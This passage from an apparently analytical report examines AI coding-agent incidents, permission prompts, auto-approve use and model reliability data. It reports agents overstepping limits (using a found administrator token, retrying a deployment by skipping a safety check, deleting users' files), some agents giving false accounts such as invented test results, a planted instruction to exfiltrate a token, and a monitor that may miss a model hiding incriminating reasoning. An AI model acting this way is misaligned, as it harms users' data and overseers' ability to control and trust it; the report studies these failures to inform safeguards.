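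Yan's point about feedback does not depend on the exact percentage. Developers who make a mistake in code usually get an error message or a failed test, but when they write a security rule in CLAUDE.md, nothing tells them whether any control enforces it. They can't tell from the wording either, since the model found matches for 23% of the rules with "never" and 19% of those with "do not", a difference well within the uncertainty.

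### Agents in front of a gate

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested what agents do when a forbidden action is available and useful. He gave Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode (an open-source harness, run with a DeepSeek model) small programming projects connected to a mock online service, and switched off their permission prompts.

Dhuri built four temptations into the projects. In one set, the service rejected the proper request, but the documentation described an older route marked "do not use". In another, much like the PocketOS case, the agent's token did not work, but a file the task did not need contained a more powerful one, and the documentation described a destructive route for administrators. In a third, a planted instruction told the agent to send its token to an extra address. In the last, a file recommended installing an invented package.

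Each set had five projects. Every agent attempted each project once with no rules file, once with a one-page rules file that included a rule about the temptation, and once with a neutral file of similar length. For the three sets that involved the online service, Dhuri also built a gate, a filter that checked each request against a fixed list and blocked and logged the forbidden ones. The gate didn't use a model, so an agent's arguments could not change what it blocked.

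He had planned to run the no-file and rules-file versions both with and without the gate. Because of an error in his script, those two versions ran only with the gate, and the neutral-file version ran only without it. The table shows in how many of the 15 runs in each cell an agent sent a forbidden request.

| Temptation | No file, gate on | Rules file, gate on | Neutral file, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|
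| Older route marked "do not use" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Destructive administrator's route | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Planted instruction to send the token | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total of 45 | 3 | 2 | 7 |

With the gate in place, agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 runs, and the gate blocked every attempt. Without it, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, though the service refused those in the three destructive cases. No agent destroyed any data. In the package set, which had no gate, an agent added the invented package in 1 of 45 runs, and that agent had the neutral file.

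The gate blocked all five attempts that agents made while it was in place. The experiment cannot show whether the rules file reduced attempts, because the difference between three and two is far too small. Agents tried more often without the gate, but those runs also had a different file, so the higher rate does not show that gates discourage attempts. All five blocked attempts, and six of the seven that got through, came from OpenCode with DeepSeek. Dhuri could not tell whether the harness or the model was responsible.

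OpenCode's use of the powerful token best shows what an instruction can do. With no rules file, the agent used the token in all five projects of the destructive set. When a rules file told it never to use a credential it had not been given for the task, the token reached the service in none of the five. But in one of those runs the agent sent seven requests to the destructive route, at least one of them with an administrator's token from a backup file, and only the gate stopped them. Five runs are too few to prove that the file changed the agent's behavior, and even if it did, it did not prevent the requests in that run.

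An agent can also follow an instruction in a way its author did not intend. In a separate set of ordinary programming tasks, Dhuri's file required idempotency keys, which stop a repeated request from taking effect twice, for any operation a program might retry. It also told agents to implement exactly what the task asked. Codex required the keys even in tasks that did not mention them, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. With the same file, the other agents' scores, including Gemini CLI's, changed by less than 2.5 points. Dhuri had not planned the conflict between the two rules, and he accepts that Codex's reading was defensible.

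### What usual obedience is worth

A user could fairly reply that agents nearly always do what people tell them. Claude Code and Codex sent no forbidden request in 60 runs behind Dhuri's gate. In 44 of the 45 runs where the service refused the proper request, the agents stopped and reported the refusal. Yue's instruction had worked for weeks. This record is a good reason to write instructions, and it may be reason enough to rely on them when a mistake would waste a few minutes.

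The absence of failures in testing is a weaker reason to rely on a written instruction when one failure could wipe out a company's records. Zero failures in 60 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of about 5%, and the chance of at least one failure grows with repeated use. If Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the time and its misses were independent, a user who gave it ten tasks that needed confirmation would have a 57% chance of at least one going ahead without a request for it.

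The rate may also differ where the instruction matters most. Dhuri's projects were small and each run could last at most 15 minutes, so the runs were unlikely to test whether a rule survives compaction. Similarly, Yue's agent behaved well for weeks on a small toy inbox, but she could learn very little from this about how it would behave in a session long enough for compaction to drop the instruction.

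Enforcement has limits too. Dhuri's gate worked because he could list the forbidden requests in advance, and Yan's results suggest that people often write rules too subtle for the available controls to enforce. Instructions will have to cover much of the rest. But an enforced limit can be cruder than the instruction and still prevent the worst outcome. Yue wanted the agent to suggest which emails to delete, which only required reading them. If its connection to her mailbox had been read-only, its deletion commands would have failed even after it had lost her instruction.

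## Whether anyone was asked: what the incident record shows

The permission prompt is the enforced limit that most users know. When an agent destroys somebody's files, people online often conclude that the user had switched the prompts off. That explains most losses only if the prompts were off in most cases and a prompt would have given the user a real chance to notice what was wrong. If both are true, users could avoid most losses by leaving the prompts on.

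Some well-known losses fit this account. In others, the user saw the command before it ran and accepted it, or the harness required approval for some actions but not for the one that did the damage. Published reports often omit the approval setting.

### Prompts switched off

In November 2025 Antigravity, a coding tool that Google had launched that month, deleted the contents of a D: drive belonging to a photographer and graphic designer in Greece. He identified himself only as Tassos M in The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025). He knew a little HTML, CSS and JavaScript but was not a developer, and he wanted a program that would sort his photographs into folders by the ratings he gave them. By the agent's account, it ran a command to clear the project's cache but targeted the root of the drive instead of the project folder. The deletion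 bypassed the Recycle Bin and Tassos could not recover the files, although he had already backed up most of them on another drive.

Tassos had been using Turbo mode, Antigravity's version of auto-approve, so nobody was asked for approval. He accepted some responsibility when Reddit users pointed this out, but he thought Google shared it for designing a system with "zero guardrails against obviously dangerous commands". Google told The Register that it was investigating.

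Another developer lost his home directory, which holds nearly all of a user's files, when Claude Code ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are project folders, but `~/` stands for the whole home directory. According to a Docker blog post, he lost his documents, his family photos and the Mac's password store, and without the password store Claude Code could no longer connect to Anthropic's servers. He wrote on Reddit that this was his first problem with yolo mode, which he had used since it became available.

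OpenAI found a similar pattern in July 2026, when it looked into a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex, said in an explanation quoted by Willison that the deletions happened most often with full access on, no sandbox and no model review. The model would try to assign a temporary folder to `$HOME`, the variable that normally holds the address of the user's home directory. It would then delete `$HOME` by mistake, along with the user's real files.

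These cases support the usual verdict fairly well. The mistake was visible in the `rm` command, and anyone who knew what `~/` meant could have refused it. The same is probably true of Antigravity's command, if it named the root of the drive, though a photographer who knew a little HTML might not have recognised the danger. The Codex deletions would have been harder to catch, because the user would have needed to know which folder `$HOME` referred to at that moment.

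### A command the user saw and let through

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering through free online courses. On 26 February 2026 he lost the database behind its course platform, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Fortune traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but Grigorev's post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, and his interview in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* show that he had several chances to stop it.

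Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure such as servers, networks and databases. Terraform records everything it manages in a state file. He wanted to add a second project to the setup that already ran the course platform, which would save him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it.

Grigorev's state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform on the new one had no record of any existing infrastructure and planned to build all of it again. He expected five or six new resources and saw about a hundred. The agent was already creating them, because he was running Claude Code in skip-permissions mode. He stopped it and told it to delete only the duplicates, leave production alone and show him the list first.

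While the agent cleaned up, Grigorev fetched an archive of the Terraform folder from his old computer and told the agent about it. He did not notice when the agent unpacked it into the working folder, replacing the new state file with the one that described production. The agent then switched from deleting duplicates one by one to `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file. Grigorev thought this sensible and let it run. It deleted the database, the network and the servers, along with the automatic backups he had been counting on. Amazon Web Services still had a copy that he could not see, and restored it 24 hours later.

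Grigorev has given two accounts of how the agent proposed the command. In Rootly's interview, he recalled the agent suggesting it, more or less as a question. In his post-mortem, he quoted the agent as announcing, "I will do a terraform destroy." Either way, in skip-permissions mode the harness would not have waited for his answer before running the command. But he read the proposal, understood it and agreed with it.

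Grigorev had switched the prompts off, but this explains the unwanted resources better than the lost database. A permission prompt before the first command would have given him time to ask why Terraform was about to create a hundred resources. A prompt before the last command would only have shown him `terraform destroy`, which he had already read and accepted.

Terraform's own confirmation step might have worked better. By default, Terraform lists everything it is about to destroy and waits for someone to type "yes". In his timeline, Grigorev calls the destructive command an "auto-approve" command, and auto-approve is Terraform's option for skipping that step. The list would have made the mistake visible by including the production database, though he might also have approved that, since he was sure that only duplicates were left.

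Grigorev took the blame and did not want to give up the tool. At first he stopped letting agents execute any commands, reviewed every plan by hand and ran every destructive action himself.

There are plainer cases of approval without understanding in the 290 reports collected by Zhong and colleagues, who found 31 in which the prompt did not tell the user enough to make an informed decision. One prompt showed only `python3 setup.py`, a routine way to install a package, but approving it authorised whatever code the script contained. Long commands can be just as unclear. When asked to replace one word in one file, Codex showed the user a chain of shell commands that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched the file for the result. It also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, the command in the chain that changes files.

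### No prompt for the action

Users can also lose files without disabling a safeguard or approving an action, because the harness was never set to ask for approval. Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let an agent write to any file in the project by default. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents using this access to overwrite credential files, change the editor's security settings and discard work the user had not yet saved to version control.

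Some protections also cover less than their names suggest. In the Cursor forum thread *Critical incident*, about an agent that deleted a user's Documents folder, a reply explained that External-File Protection covers only the built-in file tools, not deletion commands in the shell. Cursor had no sandbox on Windows at the time, so a command the agent was allowed to run could reach anywhere on the disk. The agent would run a deletion command without confirmation if Auto-Run was on or the user had put that command on the allowlist. A user with the protection on could therefore lose files outside the project without seeing a prompt.

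When Operator bought a dozen eggs, the safeguard was a confirmation prompt that the model was supposed to issue but did not. In the deletion at Replit, the only substitute for a prompt was a written freeze on changes.

Blaming these users for turning off the prompts would be wrong, or at least unproven. Telling them to turn the prompts on would not have helped much unless the harness had a prompt for the action involved.

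### A setting nobody reported

In September 2026 a developer posted on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post was gone by the time TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported the claim on 25 September, so most of what is known comes from news stories about that one post.

The fullest of these is InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian article whose title means "I broke something". The developer was working on software that analyses historical prices of stock options. He told the agent to copy the files it needed, repair the copies, test them and leave the originals alone. The first ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test environment called the mirror, which contained 614 Windows junctions. A junction looks like a folder but points to a folder elsewhere, and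 these pointed to the developer's live files.

When the agent cleared the mirror, it treated the junctions as ordinary folders and deleted the files they led to. It removed about 55,550 files, though only about 7,300 were meant to be deleted. The deletion also damaged Git, the version-control system that should have made recovery easy. Git still had a list of thousands of file names but had lost the stored contents, so the developer could see what was missing but couldn't restore it from Git.

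Neither InternetUA nor SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the approval setting, so it remains unknown whether the developer had turned the prompts off, approved the clean-up or used a mode that did not require approval. Reddit users focused instead on the lack of a copy of the project on another machine.

The setting may not have mattered much. The deletion was so fast that it probably took one command or a short script, and the prompt would probably have named the mirror, which the developer wanted cleared. To refuse, he would have had to remember the junctions and guess that the command would follow them.

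### A television series that no agent deleted

The Swedish case should not be in the record. On 14 October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality series due on the channel TV4 in November. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarised the claim. Unnamed sources said that the production company had let an agent into the server holding the edit, and that the agent had wiped the whole project beyond recovery. TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about AI being involved.

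Later that day, Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, added a denial from TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist. She said that it was not an AI agent "that acted independently", and blamed human error and a failed backup. Landymore noted that this did not rule out AI. This is a fair reading, because an agent might have been acting on someone's orders.

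Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported on 19 October that an investigation by the broadcaster, TV4, had found human error and no AI involvement. C21Media also carried the denial, in *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay*. TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, but it has publicly stood behind its finding, while the original claim rests on unnamed sources. On that evidence, there was no agent and so no approval setting to establish. The raw footage survived, and the production company is re-editing the series for 2027.

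Programmers make the same mistake about their own machines. One developer publicly blamed Claude Code for repeatedly destroying his uncommitted changes, then found that the cause was a tool he had built and left running.

### What 290 reports add

A handful of famous cases cannot show how common each situation is. The best attempt at a wider view is a study by Zhong and colleagues, published at SOSP 2026, a leading operating systems conference. Of its 290 reports, 205 came from GitHub issues (public pages where users report software faults), 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Claude Code accounted for 97 reports and Codex for 61.

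Besides the 158 incidents with confirmed harm, the collection includes 49 exploits, in which somebody demonstrated a way to attack the agent, and 83 weaknesses, which are flaws with no demonstrated effect. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They developed their categories by analysing 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its labels.

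One report could have several causes, so the shares in this table add up to more than 100%.

| Where a cause lay | Reports | Share of 290 | What it included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | 218 | 75% | Guardrails that failed (147); fixed rules that were too loose or too strict (130) |
| Model | 168 | 58% | Wrong actions (130); instructions not followed (56); obeying instructions that an attacker had planted (21) |
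| User review | 105 | 36% | Auto-approve (80); uninformative prompts (31) |

Auto-approve was a cause in 80 of the 290 reports, or about 28%. The share might be higher among the 158 incidents of real harm, since a researcher can find a flaw in a filter without anyone's approval setting being involved. Even if all 80 reports were among those incidents, the share would be only 51%. The true share could still be larger, because some people who had switched the prompts off will not have mentioned it.

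The ranking of the three causes deserves some caution. People use GitHub issues to complain about products, so a collection drawn mainly from them will contain many product faults. The weaknesses and exploits probably skew the ranking the same way, since security researchers tend to look for holes in the harness. The authors also built YoloFS, a filesystem meant to make up for what harnesses lack. The 218 is a poor basis for saying that harnesses cause three-quarters of all losses, though none of this makes it wrong as a count of the reports they collected.

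The causes also affect one another. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. This could count as the user's choice, the model's error or a fault in a harness that offered only settings too strict for the job or too loose to be safe. Because the counts overlap, an incident like this can be counted under all three causes, though people usually blame only the user.

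Zhong and colleagues also found that agents overwrote files in 44% of the 207 incidents and exploits, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In 42%, the harm reached system files, personal files or secrets outside the project, so keeping the project under version control would not have covered it.

The apologies that made several incidents famous were unusual. Among reports that described how the agent reacted, 68% said it carried on as if nothing had happened, 21% said it recognised the harm and apologised, and 11% said it gave false accounts, such as invented test results. Most users (83%) noticed the harm immediately, 10% found out later, and 8% remained unaware until someone else, typically a security researcher, reported the problem. The real share of unnoticed harm is surely higher, because users rarely report harm they are unaware of.

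Only some of the 290 reports showed whether the user could recover. Among those, 40% of cases were unrecoverable (23% total losses and 17% partial ones), 29% took substantial work to reverse, and 31% were easy to reverse. People may be more inclined to write about a permanent loss than about one they fixed in a minute. Even so, a prompt before the action matters more when the action may be impossible to undo.

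### Honest mistakes and overeager action

What a prompt can do also depends on how the agent went wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes two ways an agent can do damage while trying to help, without an attacker's involvement. In overeager behaviour, the agent understands what the user wants but goes beyond what the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges how much an action will affect, for example by assuming a shared resource exists only for testing.

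Several of Anthropic's examples come from its internal incident log. An engineer asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it began deleting branches on the shared server, although the engineer may have meant only local copies. Another agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. A third retried a deployment that had failed a safety check, using an option that skipped the check. Anthropic classes such behaviour as overeager, and users experience it as overreach. The PocketOS agent, which searched for a token and deleted a volume nobody had mentioned, fits this description closely.

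In most of the new cases in this part of the record, the agent was doing roughly what it was supposed to do but was wrong about what its command would affect. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes one case in which the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup, deleted it and replied, "Sorry, typo".

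| Case | Were prompts on? | What the agent got wrong | Could a reader have seen it in the command? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity drive | No | The location of the cache | Probably |
| `rm` command ending in `~/` | No, by the developer's account | One extra item in a list | Yes |
| Codex home directories | Mostly no | Which folder `$HOME` referred to | Only with knowledge of the earlier steps |
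| Course platform | No, but the user accepted the proposal | What the state file now covered | No |
| 48,218 files | Unknown | Whether 614 folders were pointers | Probably not |

The last column matters more to the argument about prompts than the second. Switching the prompts off removed a useful check when the error was in the text of the command. But when the agent was wrong about the state of the machine, the command looked right, and the user was likely to share the agent's mistake. Grigorev, who knew Terraform well enough to teach it, shared the agent's belief that `terraform destroy` would remove only the duplicates.

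In principle, an overeager action should be easier to refuse, because the user does not need to know anything hidden about the machine. Someone who asked for a login error to be fixed can see that deleting a volume is a different job. But the user has to read and understand the approval prompt, and during a long task an agent can propose many steps that the user never mentioned but would want.

Anthropic's distinction between mistaken and overeager actions is not always easy to draw, because one action can be both. The first label concerns what the agent believed, and the second concerns what it had permission to do. Anthropic describes one of its overeager cases as deleting remote branches "from a misinterpreted instruction", which sounds like a mistake. In another, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the closest name. If it chose wrongly, it was mistaken about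 the job, but it was also overeager because it acted on a guess when it could have asked.

The 290 reports can't be divided neatly between overeager action and honest mistakes. Zhong and colleagues counted 50 reports in which the model understood the task but went beyond its scope, which is close to overeager action. One agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. They counted 27 in which the model used a tool incorrectly, which is close to an honest mistake. In one of these, the model tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the home directory instead. But the largest group, 76 reports in which the model pursued the wrong goal, could contain either.

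### The missing denominator

None of these sources counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Without that number, the 28% cannot show whether auto-approve is dangerous.

The 80 reports from auto-approve sessions could make auto-approve look riskier, safer or no different, depending on what share of all sessions used it. This assumes that the other 210 reports all came from sessions with some form of check, and that users in both groups were equally likely to report a problem. If 10% of sessions ran under auto-approve, they produced reports at about 3.4 times the rate of the others. At 28%, the two rates would be equal, and at 50%, the auto-approve rate would be only about 0.4 times the other.

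Even an accurate figure for the share of sessions run without approval prompts would not show whether turning them off makes incidents more likely, because users do not choose their settings at random. Some turn off the prompts only inside a disposable machine, where little can go wrong. Others do so for long, ambitious jobs, which give an agent more chances to make a mistake. The developer who lost his home directory had used yolo mode without trouble since it first became available, and those earlier sessions would not have appeared in any incident collection.

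Which incidents get recorded depends partly on how good the story is. The Reddit post about the 48,218 files drew more than 1,400 replies in five days, helped by the agent's message telling the developer to stop and read because it had broken something. The Swedish story reached English-language readers the day it appeared, five days before the finding that cleared AI. Deletions that users reverse in ten seconds don't make the news, and a company that loses data without the public noticing may prefer not to disclose it.

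Explanations of the causes also come largely from the people involved, who may not know the cause or may have reasons to prefer one explanation over another. A user who wants sympathy may leave out the approval setting, while a vendor has good reason to mention it. Sottiaux's account of the Codex deletions is plausible and specific, and OpenAI was in a good position to investigate, but the account also attributes most of the problem to a mode that users had to switch on.

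Details also get lost in retelling. *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025) is an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. Its AI-generated summary states that the tool bypassed safeguards and caused irreversible loss, whereas The Register described the deletion as bypassing the Recycle Bin. The summary does not mention Turbo mode, or that Tassos had most of his files on another drive. Someone who relied on it would think that a safeguard had been on and had failed, when the user had turned off the relevant one.

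Larger counts do not solve these problems. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera, a security company, sells a product called Agent Guardian, so it benefits if companies worry about such damage. The cases may still be real, but the count does not measure how often agents cause harm. It also cannot be added to Zhong and colleagues' 158 incidents, because the two collections may include many of the same events.

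## How fast users hand over permissions, and whether reliability keeps pace

Anthropic has since published some of the missing data on how common auto-approve is. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode (auto-approve). Auto-approve was a cause in 28% of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. If a quarter of all sessions ran in that mode, they produced reports at a rate roughly 15% higher than the rest. The comparison is rough because the reports cover many products over two years and users can enter bypass mode partway through a session, but it does not suggest that auto-approved sessions are many times more dangerous than others.

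Total harm can grow even as agents become more reliable, if more and more sessions run without review. The argument for expecting this is that users widen an agent's permissions as they get used to it, and do so faster than its reliability improves. They respond to familiarity and finished work rather than to tests of how often the agent destroys things, so unreviewed harm grows. There is good evidence that users widen permissions with experience, but much weaker evidence for the rest of the argument.

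### What Anthropic measured in Claude Code

The main source on experience is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It uses two sets of data. The Claude Code data covers whole sessions, including how long the agent worked and when users stepped in. The data from Anthropic's public API, through which customers build their own agents, covers thousands of different uses, but only as separate tool calls. For privacy reasons the researchers could not read the underlying data, so Claude classified it.

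Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

The longest turns also got longer between October 2025 and January 2026. The 99.9th percentile (the length only one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, so the most ambitious uses changed rather than ordinary ones. The longest turns got somewhat shorter from mid-January, while the number of users doubled.

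The auto-approve curve may partly reflect differences between light and heavy users, not just individuals changing their habits. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been readier than most to switch off the prompts from the start. Part of the gradual rise, which Anthropic describes as a steady build-up of trust, could therefore come from lighter users dropping out of the data at higher session counts. Anthropic also mentions another cause, which is that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users were just getting round to changing a setting.

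In the API data, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks such as writing a compiler. Across a sample of 998,481 calls, 73% seemed to have some human involvement, but that figure is probably too high because Claude tended to identify human involvement where there was none.

Only 0.8% of the API calls appeared irreversible, but an agent makes many calls. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a typical session had about four turns and a typical turn had around 10 actions. At the API's rate, that would mean about one irreversible action for every three sessions. The rate in Claude Code may be different, since the API figure includes actions such as emailing customers. Most irreversible actions are also ones that somebody wanted.

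### What the later figures add

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reported that this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. It also reported that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter, a program such as `python` that runs whatever code it receives. It is unclear whether those percentages refer to all active users, in which case nearly half let Claude Code run arbitrary code without a prompt, or only to those with rules, in which case about a quarter did.

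That growth cannot last, because at one percentage point a week everyone would have a rule within a year. The measure also rises more easily than it falls, because it still counts users who wrote one rule and forgot it. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, but that figure also includes people who did so only once.

None of this shows that full auto-approve became more common after February. The later figure of 25% covers all interactive sessions and lies within the earlier range of 20% to over 40%. Partial permissions did spread, and these leave a user formally in manual approval while most of the dangerous commands run without a prompt. Users approved 97% of the prompts that did appear. Anthropic's switch to model review as the default in August will make later figures hard to compare with these.

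The work moved closer to live systems. Anthropic found that the share of sessions spent deploying, configuring, monitoring or otherwise operating software rose from 14% to 21% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Tests usually catch a bad edit made during a repair, but a bad command during a deployment can hurt customers. Users in these sessions made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, which include the choice of commands.

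### How much better an agent would have to become

The expected number of unreviewed harmful actions is the number of actions, times the share that go unreviewed, times the share that are harmful. If an agent takes 10,000 actions, 20% go unreviewed, and one in 1,000 is harmful, the expected number is two. If the unreviewed share doubles to 40%, the rate of harmful actions must halve to one in 2,000 to keep the expected number at two. If the agent also takes twice as many actions, the rate must fall to one in 4,000.

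This assumes that the newly unreviewed actions are as risky as those that already went unreviewed. The unreviewed share can double with little extra danger if users first stop reviewing actions inside disposable test machines, but halving the error rate will not offset that doubling if they stop reviewing actions during deployments.

Reviewers also miss things, so some of the harm from unreviewed actions would have happened even with review. The table shows how much additional harm the doubling causes at different levels of reviewer vigilance.

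| Share of harmful actions that reviewers stop | Harmful actions that go ahead, 20% unreviewed | Harmful actions that go ahead, 40% unreviewed | Fall in error rate needed to stay level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 70% | 14% |
| 10% | 92% | 94% | 2% |

To make up for the lost review, the agent's error rate has to halve if reviewers catch every harmful action. If they catch only one in ten, a small improvement is enough, because nearly all the harm was already getting through. Widening permissions is therefore most worrying if approval prompts work well, while if they work badly, the harm that people approve is the more urgent problem.

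### Whether users respond to tested reliability

There is only indirect evidence that users widen permissions without waiting for tests to show that agents have become safer, because the data measure how long agents work in a turn rather than what they are allowed to destroy. Anthropic points out that the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump with each release. Anthropic suggests that users were also building trust, trying harder tasks and benefiting from a better product. The newsletter Latent Space noted that their length rebounded with the release of Claude Opus 4.6, so new models may have some effect.

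Personal experience is a poor guide to rare disasters. If one session in 2,000 ended in a serious loss, about 69% of users would still get through 750 sessions without one. Such a record is strong evidence against a risk as high as one in 100, because hardly anyone would then get that far without a loss. But users cannot tell from it whether the risk is one in 2,000 or one in 20,000, and that difference matters a great deal to a company with a production database.

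Users can also tell whether an agent finished a task more easily than they can tell what else it did. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, measured side effects that a check of the finished task would miss. Agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs on file-management tasks. They disturbed the working environment in up to 53% of runs on system tasks, for example by installing software or running `git checkout`, which can discard unsaved changes. These are the highest rates measured, not averages, and many of the changes would do no harm. Still, a user who judged these agents only by their finished tasks would have trusted them too much.

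Permissions granted to one model can also carry over to its successor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model's release in July, stated that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, although rarely in absolute terms. A Codex user who had learned to trust GPT-5.5 with full access and left that setting on gave GPT-5.6 the same access, even though OpenAI had found it more likely to overreach.

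Anthropic reported that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts, so they are not simply indifferent. They evidently have views about where the work should go, and a plan gives them something they can judge. They therefore probably track an agent's usefulness fairly well, but neither Anthropic's figures nor the benchmark suggests that they track its destructive errors.

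### Reliability from one model to the next

OpenAI's system cards allow the most direct comparison over time. In one test, the evaluators put a simulated user's changes and data in the agent's workspace and check whether the agent finishes its task without overwriting them. In another, the agent has to undo its own work after a long session while leaving the user's changes alone. The scores below come from the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) and the GPT-5.6 card (July 2026), and higher scores are better.

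| Model | Avoided destructive action, April | Preserved user's work after long sessions, April | Avoided overwriting user's data, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 0.83 |

If the scores are read as success rates, failures fell from 24% for GPT-5.2-Codex to 10% for GPT-5.5, enough to offset a doubling of the unreviewed share. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, then failed about 40% more often than GPT-5.5 on the same card. OpenAI explained that it had given earlier models extra cautionary prompts, and had tried to train GPT-5.6 to be careful without them while working more independently. Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44 on a stricter measure, which requires finishing the task correctly and overwriting nothing.

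"Reliability" covers several abilities that need not improve together. GPT-5.3-Codex was better than its predecessor at avoiding destructive actions but worse at preserving the user's work after a long session. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 on both of those tests, but when OpenAI replayed parts of internal coding sessions with each model, it found GPT-5.5 slightly more misaligned. GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on what it could change, or took action when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of this was minor, and the rate of incidents at the second-highest severity level was 0.01% for both models.

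The large improvement came in September with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a new test in simulated workplace applications such as email, browsers and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions confusing, but every task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the test with and without its confirmation policy, a written instruction that tells the model when to ask the user. Users get this policy by default.

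| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Under the default policy, the overall rate fell by more than 60% from one model to the next. By the earlier arithmetic, that drop would offset a rise in the unreviewed share to about 2.7 times its size. The table is also evidence that written instructions help, since the policy alone cut Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%.

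The zeros are weaker evidence than the large differences. Sol scored 0.0% on destructive actions with the policy in place, yet GPT-5.6 deleted users' home directories in July. Both can be true because the test used office applications, while the deletions happened in Codex. A zero for Astra on this test therefore does not show that a Codex user's files are safe. OpenAI added a similar warning to the card six days after publishing it, saying that a test with no observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

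OpenAI also simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, which more closely resemble the use this report covers. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misalignment than Sol, although it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval. The flags came from a monitor that judged the model's written reasoning, and the same card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning, so some of the drop could reflect a change in what the model wrote rather than in what it did. The workplace results also suggest an improvement, so a real improvement is still the best explanation, but its size on coding tasks is uncertain.

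On these figures, reliability improved quickly up to April, fell in July and rose sharply in September, so it did not lag steadily behind permissions. The claim that users hand over permissions faster than agents become reliable was plausible for someone who had just moved to GPT-5.6, but looks wrong for someone who then moved to GPT-6 Astra. A more exact comparison is difficult because the permission figures describe users of Anthropic's product and the reliability figures describe OpenAI's models. OpenAI also made its tests deliberately difficult, so they can show the direction of change but not how often an agent destroys something in ordinary use.

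### What agents do when a limit stops them

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, August 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks under three levels of restriction. The test imposed the kinds of limits that broad permissions remove. At the strictest level, the agents had no administrator rights, could write only to certain folders and could reach only approved websites. The researchers did not tell the agents about the limits, so a failed command was the first sign of one.

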